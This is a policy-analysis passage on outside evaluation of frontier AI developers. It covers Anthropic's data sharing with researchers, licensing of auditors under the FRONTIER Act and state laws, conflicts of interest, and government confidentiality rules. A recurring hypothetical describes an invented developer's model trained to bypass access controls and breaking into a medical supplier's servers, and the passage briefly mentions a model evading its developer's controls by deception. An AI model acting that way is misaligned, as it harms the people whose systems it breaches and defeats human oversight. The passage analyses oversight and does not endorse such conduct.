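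Oxford's questions are especially vulnerable to this problem. Anthropic's original accuracy tests covered conversation topics, and the company says nobody should cite those tests to support judgments about users' emotions or the model's behaviour. If Claude reads a friendly exchange and rates both sides as warm, some of the link between Claude's warmth and the user's mood may come from the rating itself.

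METR had a better check, which was to compare Claude's time estimates with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. The two were correlated. But if Claude doubled every estimate, the correlation would be just as strong and the apparent time savings would be twice as large. The comparison between older and newer models would still hold despite that error, provided people gave both the same kinds of task. METR's earlier *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) checked 100 messages labelled as typed by a person and found none obviously mislabelled. METR couldn't make that check with Anthropic's data.

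Anthropic commissioned an outside check on privacy, giving a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the results. The team identified no users, but it did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source project. A similar audit of accuracy would be harder, because someone would have to read real conversations. Anthropic could ask some users for permission and let outside researchers label those users' conversations by hand on Anthropic's computers.

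The teams also don't know everything about what Anthropic left out. It altered or removed groups covering 4.28% of conversations in the Stanford data, 3.85% in Oxford's and 2.96% in METR's. Anthropic says it shared most evidence of misuse and withheld only descriptions of how people got around its safeguards, but Shao and colleagues write that it removed conversations that broke its usage policies. Anthropic has published the results as the teams received them, so anyone can check their calculations, but a researcher who wants to measure misuse can't recover the missing part.

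## Licensing, registration and independence of evaluators

None of the evaluators described so far needed official permission to do the work. OpenAI picked its four assessors and Anthropic picked METR, and each company judged for itself whether its evaluators were competent and independent. American lawmakers have begun to take over part of that judgment.

A licence is official permission to do work that is otherwise prohibited. An official examines each applicant and can later revoke the licence. A register is a public list of people or firms that have met set conditions, which may be as simple as supplying their details and paying a fee. A government can also publish criteria for evaluators and leave the developer to find one that meets them. Evaluators then don't apply for approval and have no official status to lose.

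Even a licensed or registered evaluator can see a developer's confidential information only if a contract with the developer allows it or a law requires the developer to disclose it.

### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026), a U.S. House bill, would create a federal licence for organisations that assess the largest AI developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

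The bill covers any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company's duties under the bill grow with its size, measured over the previous 36 months and across all its affiliates.

| Tier | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any | Any | None required |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Annual audit |
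| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Annual audit and continuing assessment by a licensed organisation |

Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican and cosponsor, said the bill focuses on "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and spares startups. This focus is a reasonable way to limit paperwork, but spending is an imperfect guide to danger. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending but not lower them, so it could not use this power to cover a small company that built a dangerous model with a cheaper training method.

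#### Annual audits

A large developer would have to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The bill defines these as risks that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. An outside auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed its framework.

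Nobody would license these auditors. The developer would choose one that had "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other. The developer could pay the auditor, but the payment couldn't depend on the result.

The auditor would have a legal right to the records, systems and staff it reasonably needed. The developer could still make the auditor work on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. These limits might not matter when reading a policy document, but they would make it very hard to review transcripts in bulk, as METR did at OpenAI.

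#### Licensed verification organizations

A very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a private assessor licensed by government to judge safety measures. The IVO would decide whether the framework and the developer's practices were good enough, including for models used only internally.

Suppose Northfield, the invented developer whose staff ignored the warning about ladder training, is big enough to need both an auditor and an IVO. If its framework never mentioned training methods, the auditor could truthfully report that the company had followed it. The IVO should notice that the framework had left out something important.

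The IVO would apply a standard called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which a model meets if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two competent assessors could easily disagree about whether a model meets it, for example if they had to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of helping someone start a pandemic.

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue the licences. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, how it would keep them up to date, how it would propose corrections, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate to ensure that the models it assessed met the standard.

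The Under Secretary would have to revoke a licence if the plan proved misleading, or if the IVO seriously departed from it or lost its independence. An IVO would also lose its licence if a model it had verified fell short, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Outdated methods would be another ground for revocation. Panels of experts would advise on granting and revoking licences.

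The licence covers only this official role. Without a licence, METR could still test Northfield's models under a contract, but Northfield couldn't count that work towards its duty to hire an IVO.

#### What an IVO could see and report

An IVO could demand unredacted material and access to staff and systems. The developer could impose security and confidentiality rules only if they were reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on its access. A developer that refused access would risk a penalty of up to $1 million a day. METR's access at Anthropic, by contrast, is based on an agreement.

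Under the bill, the IVO would also send its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. In the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI commented on drafts and removed passages before anyone outside saw the report. Northfield would have no chance to soften findings about ladder training before the government read them.

Within 30 days, Northfield would publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, describing each redaction and the reason for it. It could remove material only as far as reasonably necessary to protect listed interests, which include trade secrets, cybersecurity, privacy and public safety, but not avoiding embarrassment.

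If federal or participating state officials thought a redaction was excessive, they could ask the Under Secretary to review it. The Under Secretary could read the original passage in private and would have to decide within 30 days. This would provide the neutral reviewer that the contracts described earlier appear to lack. The IVO would know best whether a redaction was misleading, but it would have no right to request a review. The reports would also be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act, under which journalists and others can request federal records.

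The rules for ordinary audit reports are less clear. Under one clause, the Under Secretary receives the redacted version, but another requires the developer to send an unredacted copy of any publication it has redacted.

#### Who pays the IVO

The developer would choose and hire its IVO, and would presumably pay it, though the bill doesn't specify who pays. The bill leaves most of the conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary, who would have to require IVOs to report their funding and to check their own staff and leaders for ties to the industry.

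Much would depend on how those regulations define "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". It could mean that an IVO takes no fees from any developer, which is difficult if developers pay for the assessments, or only that its staff own no shares in the companies. A strict definition might disqualify an organisation that accepts gifts from investors in AI companies or free access to models.

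The bill does not stop Northfield from replacing a strict IVO with a more lenient one. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an earlier finding, which would help catch a lenient IVO. Requiring the developer to explain publicly why it had changed IVOs would be better still.

#### Pre-emption and the bill's progress

The bill would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose new substantive obligations on AI developers regarding transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 as the targets. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and apply general laws.

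One national rule would be simpler for developers, but if pre-emption began on enactment, the public could lose state protections before the federal ones applied. The bill sets no separate start date for pre-emption, and it would give developers at least a year to publish frameworks and arrange their first audits. The duty to hire an IVO would begin no earlier than a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one that could take on a client.

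As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees on 23 July. On 10 September, MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, described federal AI legislation as stalled. Five days later, OpenAI announced its support for parts of the bill, including independent audits. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026), this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment.

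As of December 2026, the bill appears to still be in committee. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### California's two laws

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on evaluators on 9 September. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organisations (IVOs), and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors.

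#### SB 813

SB 813 uses the federal bill's name for these organisations, but its designation is closer to a seal of approval than a licence. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no company is required to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, calls the framework voluntary.

The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and criteria. Companies, universities and nonprofits that audit AI can then apply. They must show that they are competent, explain their methods, and supply documents that let the agency check their claims. The agency must consider whether applicants can assess risks, have enough technical experts, manage conflicts of interest and remain free of the assessed company's control.

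An IVO may charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must take account of conflicts, misleading reports, poor records and cybersecurity lapses, among other things.

The cybersecurity condition is sensible for organisations that hold developers' secrets, but the agency will need to apply it carefully. METR published a detailed account of the two security incidents it had in 2026. If a designated IVO could lose its status for such an honest disclosure, it would have a reason not to disclose later incidents.

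SB 813 doesn't give an IVO any right to a developer's information. A developer's main reason to hire one may be its reputation. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, a court can also treat an audit done to a standard identified under the law as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

#### AB 1405

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without joining the AB 1405 register, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the controls a company needs to comply with state law. The register works like a licence for these audits, but no official has to test applicants' skill before registering them.

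An auditor registers by paying an annual fee and giving the Government Operations Agency its contact details, qualifications, a description of its services and its operating procedure, from which it may redact trade secrets. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement. A registration number on an advertisement therefore shows only that the auditor has filed its details.

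Registered auditors must follow rules on independence and competence:

- They can't audit a company if they have a business or other relationship with it that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgment.
- They can't audit a system they materially helped to design or run.
- Nobody may negotiate for a job with the company while working on the audit.
- Someone who worked at the company in the previous 12 months can't audit matters for which they had significant responsibility.
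- The team must have the skills needed for the particular audit.

An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The enacted law allows an auditor to accept a job there within days of finishing the audit. The prospect of such a job could influence the audit even if nobody mentions it. But a year's ban would make the work less attractive to specialists, who have few other places to use their skills.

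Lawmakers also dropped a general ban on disclosing confidential information, so the auditor's contract will largely have to cover confidentiality. The auditor gives its report to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The law also doesn't entitle the auditor to information, but if the company withholds evidence, the auditor must describe the gap in the report.

Members of the public can report misconduct, and the law protects auditors' employees who do so. The agency may investigate an auditor and remove it from the register after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants can satisfy the main independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant has broken the law, it refers the case to the state accountancy board.

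Running the register could be expensive. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025) reported an estimate of $5 million to $10 million a year for an earlier version. The law lets the agency recover its reasonable costs through fees. If only a few dozen auditors registered and their fees had to cover costs that high, each would pay well over $100,000 a year, which a small nonprofit might not be able to afford.

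METR's current work at Anthropic probably isn't a covered audit, because METR is studying risks under an agreement, not certifying compliance with state law. But SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so an evaluator hired to check whether a developer had done so might need to register.

The federal bill might leave both California laws in force, because AB 1405 places obligations on auditors and SB 813 doesn't require developers to do anything. But it would take away much of the registered auditors' work on frontier models by blocking the state safety duties they might audit developers against.

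### Illinois's compulsory audit

Illinois, which enacted SB 315 in July 2026, is the only state that requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives Illinois's revenue threshold as $500 million. The FRONTIER Act's threshold for audits is much lower, but it adds a spending condition. A well-funded developer with few customers could therefore need an audit under the federal bill but not in Illinois.

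In Illinois, a frontier AI developer chooses its own auditor, which must have technical expertise in AI safety. The state doesn't license or register these auditors. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other beyond payment for the audit. The payment can't depend on the result, according to *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which the law firm McDermott wrote before the bill became law.

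The law requires the developer to give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report and send them to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. Penalties run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

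The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of the law, identifies the agency as the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The agency receives reports but has no list of approved auditors. If an auditor proves incompetent, the attorney general would act mainly against the developer that hired it.

That version's definition of "deploy" also excludes giving a model to an outsider mainly for research or evaluation, according to the Illinois General Assembly text. The FRONTIER Act has a similar exception. Deploying a new model triggers a duty to publish a report on it, so without the exception a developer might have to announce a secret model before letting an evaluator test it.

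### The European code and the White House Accord

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the least strict of the written rules. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified outside evaluators test their most capable models. The evaluators should have significant expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models and suitable information security, and they should agree to protect confidential information.

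The developer decides whether an evaluator meets these criteria. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises developers under the AI Act, can question that decision, but evaluators don't apply to it for permission. An evaluator that meets every criterion still has no right to test a company's model before release.

Signatories can do without outside evaluators if a model is at least as safe as a similar one they have already assessed, or if they looked for a qualified evaluator early enough and couldn't find one. If they couldn't find one, they must allow for the extra uncertainty in their own risk assessment. This second exception keeps a shortage of evaluators from delaying every release, though a developer could make evaluators harder to find by offering poor terms.

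The White House Accord on Super Intelligence contains even less detail about who is qualified. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reported that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable.

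The accord doesn't give auditors any right to information. A company could hire METR and give it extensive access, or hire a firm with no experience of frontier models, and nobody could sue the company for choosing the second firm. The accord may still have some effect, since a company that publicly promised an audit would have to explain why it never had one.

| Scheme | Who applies | What is checked | Who can withdraw the status | Right to information |
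|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, IVOs | Organisations that want a federal licence | Methods, staff and independence | Under Secretary of Commerce | Yes, enforced by penalties |
| FRONTIER Act, auditors | Nobody; the developer chooses | Competence and financial interests, by the developer | Nobody; there is no official status | Yes, under the developer's security rules |
| SB 813 | Auditors that want designation | Expertise, methods, conflicts and independence | Government Operations Agency | No |
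| AB 1405 | Anyone who conducts covered audits | Registration details; conduct if someone complains | Government Operations Agency | No |
| SB 315 | Nobody; the developer chooses | Competence and financial interests, by the developer | Nobody; there is no official status | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Nobody, for tests before release | Expertise, security and confidentiality, by the developer | Nobody; there is no official status | Only what the signatory has promised |
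| White House Accord | Nobody | No known criteria | Nobody; there is no official status | No |

Only the FRONTIER Act and SB 315 would require developers to show evaluators confidential material. The FRONTIER Act is still a bill. SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Carahsoft, and its audits start a year later. California has done more to regulate evaluators but leaves them to negotiate access with developers.

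### Accenture and the meaning of independence

The company under examination usually pays the examiner, and these rules all have to address that. Banning such payments would leave evaluators dependent on donors or taxpayers. The American laws and the FRONTIER Act's audit rules instead allow ordinary fees and forbid fees that depend on the result. This prevents the crudest form of bias, but an evaluator can still hope that a favourable report will lead to another contract.

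Accenture, Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, has a commercial interest in Claude beyond future evaluation work. In December 2025, the two companies announced a joint business group and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture helps clients adopt AI, so a damaging report about Claude could hurt a product its consultants are trying to sell. Faculty, the Accenture business working with Anthropic as an evaluator, may have its own managers and methods, but it is still part of Accenture.

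The researchers who signed September's open letter object to this kind of arrangement. Anthropic says its evaluators control their own conclusions, and it has so far given Faculty less access than it has given METR. Limiting Faculty's access may reduce the damage a biased evaluator could do, but it doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

A firm like Accenture has thousands of clients, so it could survive the loss of Anthropic's evaluation fees more easily than a small firm could. It can also hire quickly and may already have strong security. But its size doesn't do much to protect its independence when the business at risk is its wider work in AI, which is worth far more than an evaluation.

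If the rules applied to this work, they would probably differ in how they treat Accenture. AB 1405 would be the hardest to satisfy, because it covers any business relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's judgment, and the joint group seems to be one. Under SB 813, the agency would consider whether an IVO manages its conflicts, so Accenture could argue that keeping Faculty separate was enough.

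How the audit rules in SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act would apply to Accenture depends on what counts as a financial interest. If the term covers only shares or similar stakes, a shared consulting business could fall outside it. Accenture would find an IVO licence harder to get, because it would have to prove its independence from an industry in which it makes money. It would most easily meet the European code's criteria on expertise and security, and the White House Accord contains no known rule that would exclude it.

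Nonprofit evaluators also have conflicts of interest. METR has accepted free model access from OpenAI and admits that it depends on good relationships with developers. A ban on consulting contracts would not reduce that dependence, because developers would still control access to their models.

The most useful rule would separate evaluation from other business with the same developer and require evaluators to publicly disclose all the money, credits and access they receive. A legal right to information would also help, because a developer could not then punish an unwelcome report by withholding information. The FRONTIER Act would provide such a right, but the developer could still choose a different independent verification organization (IVO) next time.

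### For and against licensing

One argument for licensing evaluators is that customers can't easily tell a careful evaluation from a superficial one, particularly when much of the evidence is confidential. A licensing authority can read the methods in private, check the staff's qualifications and exclude incompetent firms. It can also make sure that the people who receive a developer's secrets have adequate security.

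Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that the FRONTIER Act would also make evaluators accountable. Fathom expects that several licensed IVOs would compete and improve their methods, and that the government could revoke an IVO's licence if its work failed in practice. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom as the source of that bill, so Fathom has helped to shape the policy it recommends.

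Competition would improve evaluations only if developers wanted rigorous ones. A developer might prefer the IVO that was quickest, cheapest or least likely to find a problem. The threat of revocation should keep an IVO from being too lenient, but catastrophes are rare, so it could approve unsafe practices for years before anything exposed its mistakes.

The bill would also protect IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed. Victims could sue only over death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would have to prove it by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is understandable, because paying for the damage could bankrupt any evaluator and insurers might refuse to cover it. But a merely careless IVO would risk its licence and reputation, not its money. This weakens the claim that the bill would hold IVOs accountable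 for results.

A more basic difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to test AI reliably enough. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in more expertise, but calls effective assessment an open challenge and notes the difficulty of building tests that measure what assessors intend.

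The FRONTIER Act would require an applicant for a licence to show that its plan is adequate to ensure that models meet the standard. No applicant could do this if the Under Secretary took the wording literally. If the Under Secretary interpreted it loosely, a licence could make an evaluation look more reliable than it was. Licensing would be easier to defend if it certified that an organisation was competent, secure and independent, without implying that its methods could guarantee safety.

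#### Bottlenecks and incumbents

Licensing limits the number of evaluators, which could cause delays. Anthropic and OpenAI have both chosen METR for some of their most sensitive evaluations. If the Under Secretary licensed METR and one other organisation, every very large developer would have to use one of them. The two evaluators could charge high prices or rush the work, and revoking either licence would leave several companies looking for a replacement at once. The government might then hesitate to revoke a licence even when it should.

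Two of the bill's provisions seem meant to address some of these problems. First, very large developers wouldn't have to hire an IVO until at least a year after the first licence went to an organisation with room for a client. That may be too short, because a single licence would start the waiting period for all of them. Second, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report each year on the number of IVOs, their capacity and any barriers to new ones.

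IVOs could also subcontract part of an assessment to specialists. SecureBio, for example, could test a model's knowledge of biological weapons without its own licence. It would have to follow the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality as the IVO, which would remain responsible for the result. This would help small organisations take part, although they would depend on a licensed competitor for work.

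Established evaluators would still have an advantage. They have methods to describe, past projects to cite and staff who have seen how a developer works internally. A new organisation may struggle to gain experience without a licence. Large accounting firms could benefit in California, where they can rely on professional standards they already follow.

The effect on competition between developers is less obvious. Compliance costs usually hurt small companies most, but the FRONTIER Act exempts them from its most expensive requirement. A developer approaching the top tier might delay spending to stay below the threshold. The rule is more likely to protect the first licensed evaluators from competition than to protect the biggest developers.

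#### Review by government

Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, would prefer that the government review the models itself. Public employees wouldn't need the developer's fees or hope for its consulting work. They could combine their findings with classified intelligence, and compare several companies without worrying that one would end the relationship. Companies would also find it harder to avoid a compulsory review than a voluntary one such as the British institute's, which Anthropic skipped in September.

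But the government would need enough specialists to do the work, and AI companies can pay them far more. An understaffed agency would itself become a bottleneck. An administration could also pressure its employees to approve a favoured company's model or delay a critic's. It could pressure a private IVO too, by threatening its licence, but several IVOs would be harder to control than one office.

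The two approaches can work together. Licensed organisations could do most of the assessments, and a small government team could repeat some of their tests on randomly chosen models. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this by letting the Under Secretary order a second assessment, but a licensed IVO would probably still carry it out. A government team running the tests itself would be better able to notice a problem that all the licensed IVOs had overlooked.

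## Government access, official confidentiality and national-security limits

Government employees already test unreleased models in the United States and Britain, nearly always with the developer's agreement. Regulators in the US and the EU can also compel companies to give them information. Secrecy laws restrict what officials can pass on. In June 2026 the US government also restricted who could use two of Anthropic's models, and the restrictions applied to some of the company's own staff.

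### Testing by agreement

The US AI Safety Institute, which signed the first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

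Developers often give CAISI models with reduced or no safeguards. Officials from other agencies may join the tests, and a taskforce of national-security experts regularly gives feedback. People outside CAISI are therefore likely to learn some of the results. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reported that CAISI is also working with OpenMined, a nonprofit, on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

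All of this access depends on the companies' consent. In May, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counted every major American developer as a participant, but Meta had not joined. Hale (2026), in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported in June that the White House was still urging Meta to join.

CAISI also lacks permanent legal standing, which leaves it exposed to political pressure. Its first choice of director in 2026, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost the job after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Commerce Department's centre, by then apparently renamed CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If a developer agrees to show its weaknesses to technical staff, the people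 deciding whether to punish it may also see the results.

The public can't easily check the terms of government access. CAISI didn't state in its announcement what it may publish or how long it keeps a company's material. An executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary process for developers and the government to work together on new models. The White House finalised a testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

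Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also relies on voluntary agreements. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that Microsoft announced one with AISI in May. AISI publishes some of its findings, but the government "does not give a running commentary" on which models it is testing, a minister said in an answer carried by Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The minister also told a UK Parliament committee that AISI often speaks to the communications regulator, Ofcom, to help it use its powers well, but he didn't say whether AISI shares developers' confidential results with it.

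Early access to a model doesn't give AISI the power to stop its release. In a House of Lords debate recorded in Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a peer claimed that AISI had found ways round the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before launch, and that Anthropic had released them anyway. The peer wanted AISI to have a legal power to delay the release of dangerous models. The minister confirmed that AISI had tested both models, but defended the existing approach, in which each industry's regulator oversees AI in that industry.

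### Powers to demand information

The EU has the most specific powers over frontier developers. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission require providers of general-purpose models to hand over the documentation they must keep under the Act, plus any other information needed to assess their compliance. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. A scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to make a request.

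Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model if the documents don't settle whether the company is complying, or if the Office needs to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). The Commission can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code. It may appoint experts to do the evaluation if they have the right expertise and are independent of AI providers, so an evaluator with a current contract at a developer might not qualify.

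Suppose Northfield, the invented developer, sells its model in Europe. The AI Office could demand an account of ladder training, the method that taught the model to bypass access controls. If the account was vague, the Office could send an expert to test the model. Northfield could not choose a friendlier expert or end the relationship after a harsh finding, but the expert would report to the Commission, not to the public.

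The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access or supplying misleading information. It gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, so there is little record of how it uses them. The Act mainly covers models on the EU market, so a developer could argue that a model it used only for its own research fell outside these powers. Several of the most important findings about Anthropic concerned such models.

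The US has no equivalent law for frontier AI, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has general powers to obtain information and has opened an industry-wide inquiry into AI developers. Under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, it can order companies to answer questions about their business even if it does not suspect them of wrongdoing. When investigating unfair or deceptive conduct, it can issue a civil investigative demand for documents and testimony. If a company refuses, the FTC must go to court to enforce its demand.

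The FTC could use these powers to find out whether Northfield told customers that its models were secure while its staff knew otherwise. It has less obvious authority to ask whether a model might help someone start a pandemic, unless the company made misleading claims about it. There doesn't appear to be any public information on which power the FTC is using in its current inquiry or what it has asked for. A company's formal request to cancel or narrow an investigative demand normally becomes public, and outsiders may first learn of the demand that way.

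### A confidential filing after an agency receives it

Suppose Northfield gives CAISI its incident report under a testing agreement and marks every page confidential. The marking helps protect the report, but it doesn't determine who can read it.

Subject to the agreement, CAISI can share the report with government officials who have a reason to see it. Those officials can't pass it to a journalist. The Trade Secrets Act, a federal criminal law, forbids government employees to disclose trade secrets and certain other business information they learned at work, including information about a company's processes and operations, unless another law authorises the disclosure. An employee who breaks it faces up to a year in prison and must lose their job.

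A journalist could request the report under the Freedom of Information Act. CAISI would have to consider Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information obtained from outside the government. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that such commercial or financial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to keep it private. The Court did not decide whether the promise is required.

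This exemption is broader than trade-secret law. It could cover even the fact that Northfield's model broke into the medical supplier's servers, if Northfield had never disclosed it. Once Northfield had announced the break-in, it would have a much weaker case for withholding the model's name and the date of the break-in.

CAISI would normally tell Northfield about the request and let it object. Under a 2016 amendment, CAISI may withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects, or if another law forbids disclosure. It must release any parts that it can reasonably separate from the exempt ones. Northfield could sue to stop a release, and the journalist could sue if CAISI refused the request.

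If Exemption 4 applies, the Trade Secrets Act will usually prevent the agency from releasing the passage voluntarily. Neither law requires officials to weigh commercial harm against the public's interest in knowing about a dangerous model, so an official who believed that customers should know about ladder training might have no lawful way to tell them.

The Freedom of Information Act doesn't authorize agencies to withhold records from Congress. The Constitution would also bar a lawsuit against a member who read part of the report aloud during a debate. Committees usually agree to protect trade secrets, but Northfield can't be sure they will.

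#### The same report at the FTC, in Brussels and in California

The FTC has stricter rules. Material that it obtains by compulsion during an investigation of possible lawbreaking, or that a company supplies voluntarily to avoid compulsion, is exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. The FTC can share it with Congress and with law-enforcement agencies that promise confidentiality, and can use it in court. An employee who publishes it without authority commits a separate crime under the FTC Act.

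Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else applying the Act, including independent experts, to protect confidential business information such as source code. Authorities may request only information that is strictly necessary and must delete it when they no longer need it. They can still issue warnings, and they can share confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it.

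EU rules on access to documents let the Commission refuse to release Northfield's report if doing so would harm Northfield's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. Exemption 4 has no such exception. Article 78 also preserves the exceptions in the EU's trade-secret directive, such as the one for revealing wrongdoing to protect the public interest. A journalist might therefore have a better argument under EU law than under US law, although a requester has to show more than that the subject is important.

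California offers the least access to individual reports. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days, and to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law exempts the incident reports and these summaries from the California Public Records Act, along with reports from employees whom SB 53 protects, so a requester can't get them even by proving that they contain no trade secrets.

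Northfield might not have to file anything under California's SB 53. A model's escape from its developer's control counts as a critical safety incident under that law if it kills or injures someone. Otherwise, the escape would probably count only if the model deceived Northfield to get around the company's controls, in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Breaking into a medical supplier's servers would not be enough by itself.

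| Who holds Northfield's report | Can the public obtain it on request? | Who else may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Only the parts that are not exempt | Other agencies, subject to the agreement; Congress |
| FTC, during an investigation of possible lawbreaking | No | Congress; law-enforcement agencies that promise confidentiality; a court |
| European Commission | Perhaps in part, if disclosure would not harm commercial interests or the public interest outweighs the harm | National authorities; appointed experts; some foreign regulators |
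| California's Office of Emergency Services | No | The governor, legislature, federal government and other state agencies |

Britain's approach is closer to the European one. Its Freedom of Information Act exempts information whose release would harm commercial interests, subject to a public-interest test. But it also exempts information that someone gave the government in confidence, if releasing it would let that person sue. AISI depends on developers' goodwill, so it has a practical reason to interpret both exemptions broadly.

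#### What the public can still learn

Large developers in California must publish their safety frameworks and, when they release a new model, a report on it. They can redact trade secrets and security details but must describe and justify what they removed. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised, combined information about incidents. Readers could learn, for instance, that there were four serious incidents, but not which companies caused them.

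The FTC can publish general findings too. In January 2025 it released a staff report on cloud companies' partnerships with AI developers, based on answers to section 6(b) orders. If it sues a company, it may reveal much more in its complaint.

Sometimes a developer publishes the government's view. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that CAISI tested the model's safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but readers of the post can't see how CAISI tested them or whether it had reservations.

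### Classification, clearance and deemed exports

Unlike commercial secrecy, which protects a company, classification protects national security, and the government can use it to keep information from the company as well as the public. Under the executive order that governs most US classification, officials can classify information only if the government owns, produces or controls it and they expect its disclosure to cause identifiable damage to national security. Northfield's own incident report would not become classified merely because it was dangerous. Nuclear-weapons design is the main exception, because the Atomic Energy Act restricts it regardless of who creates it.

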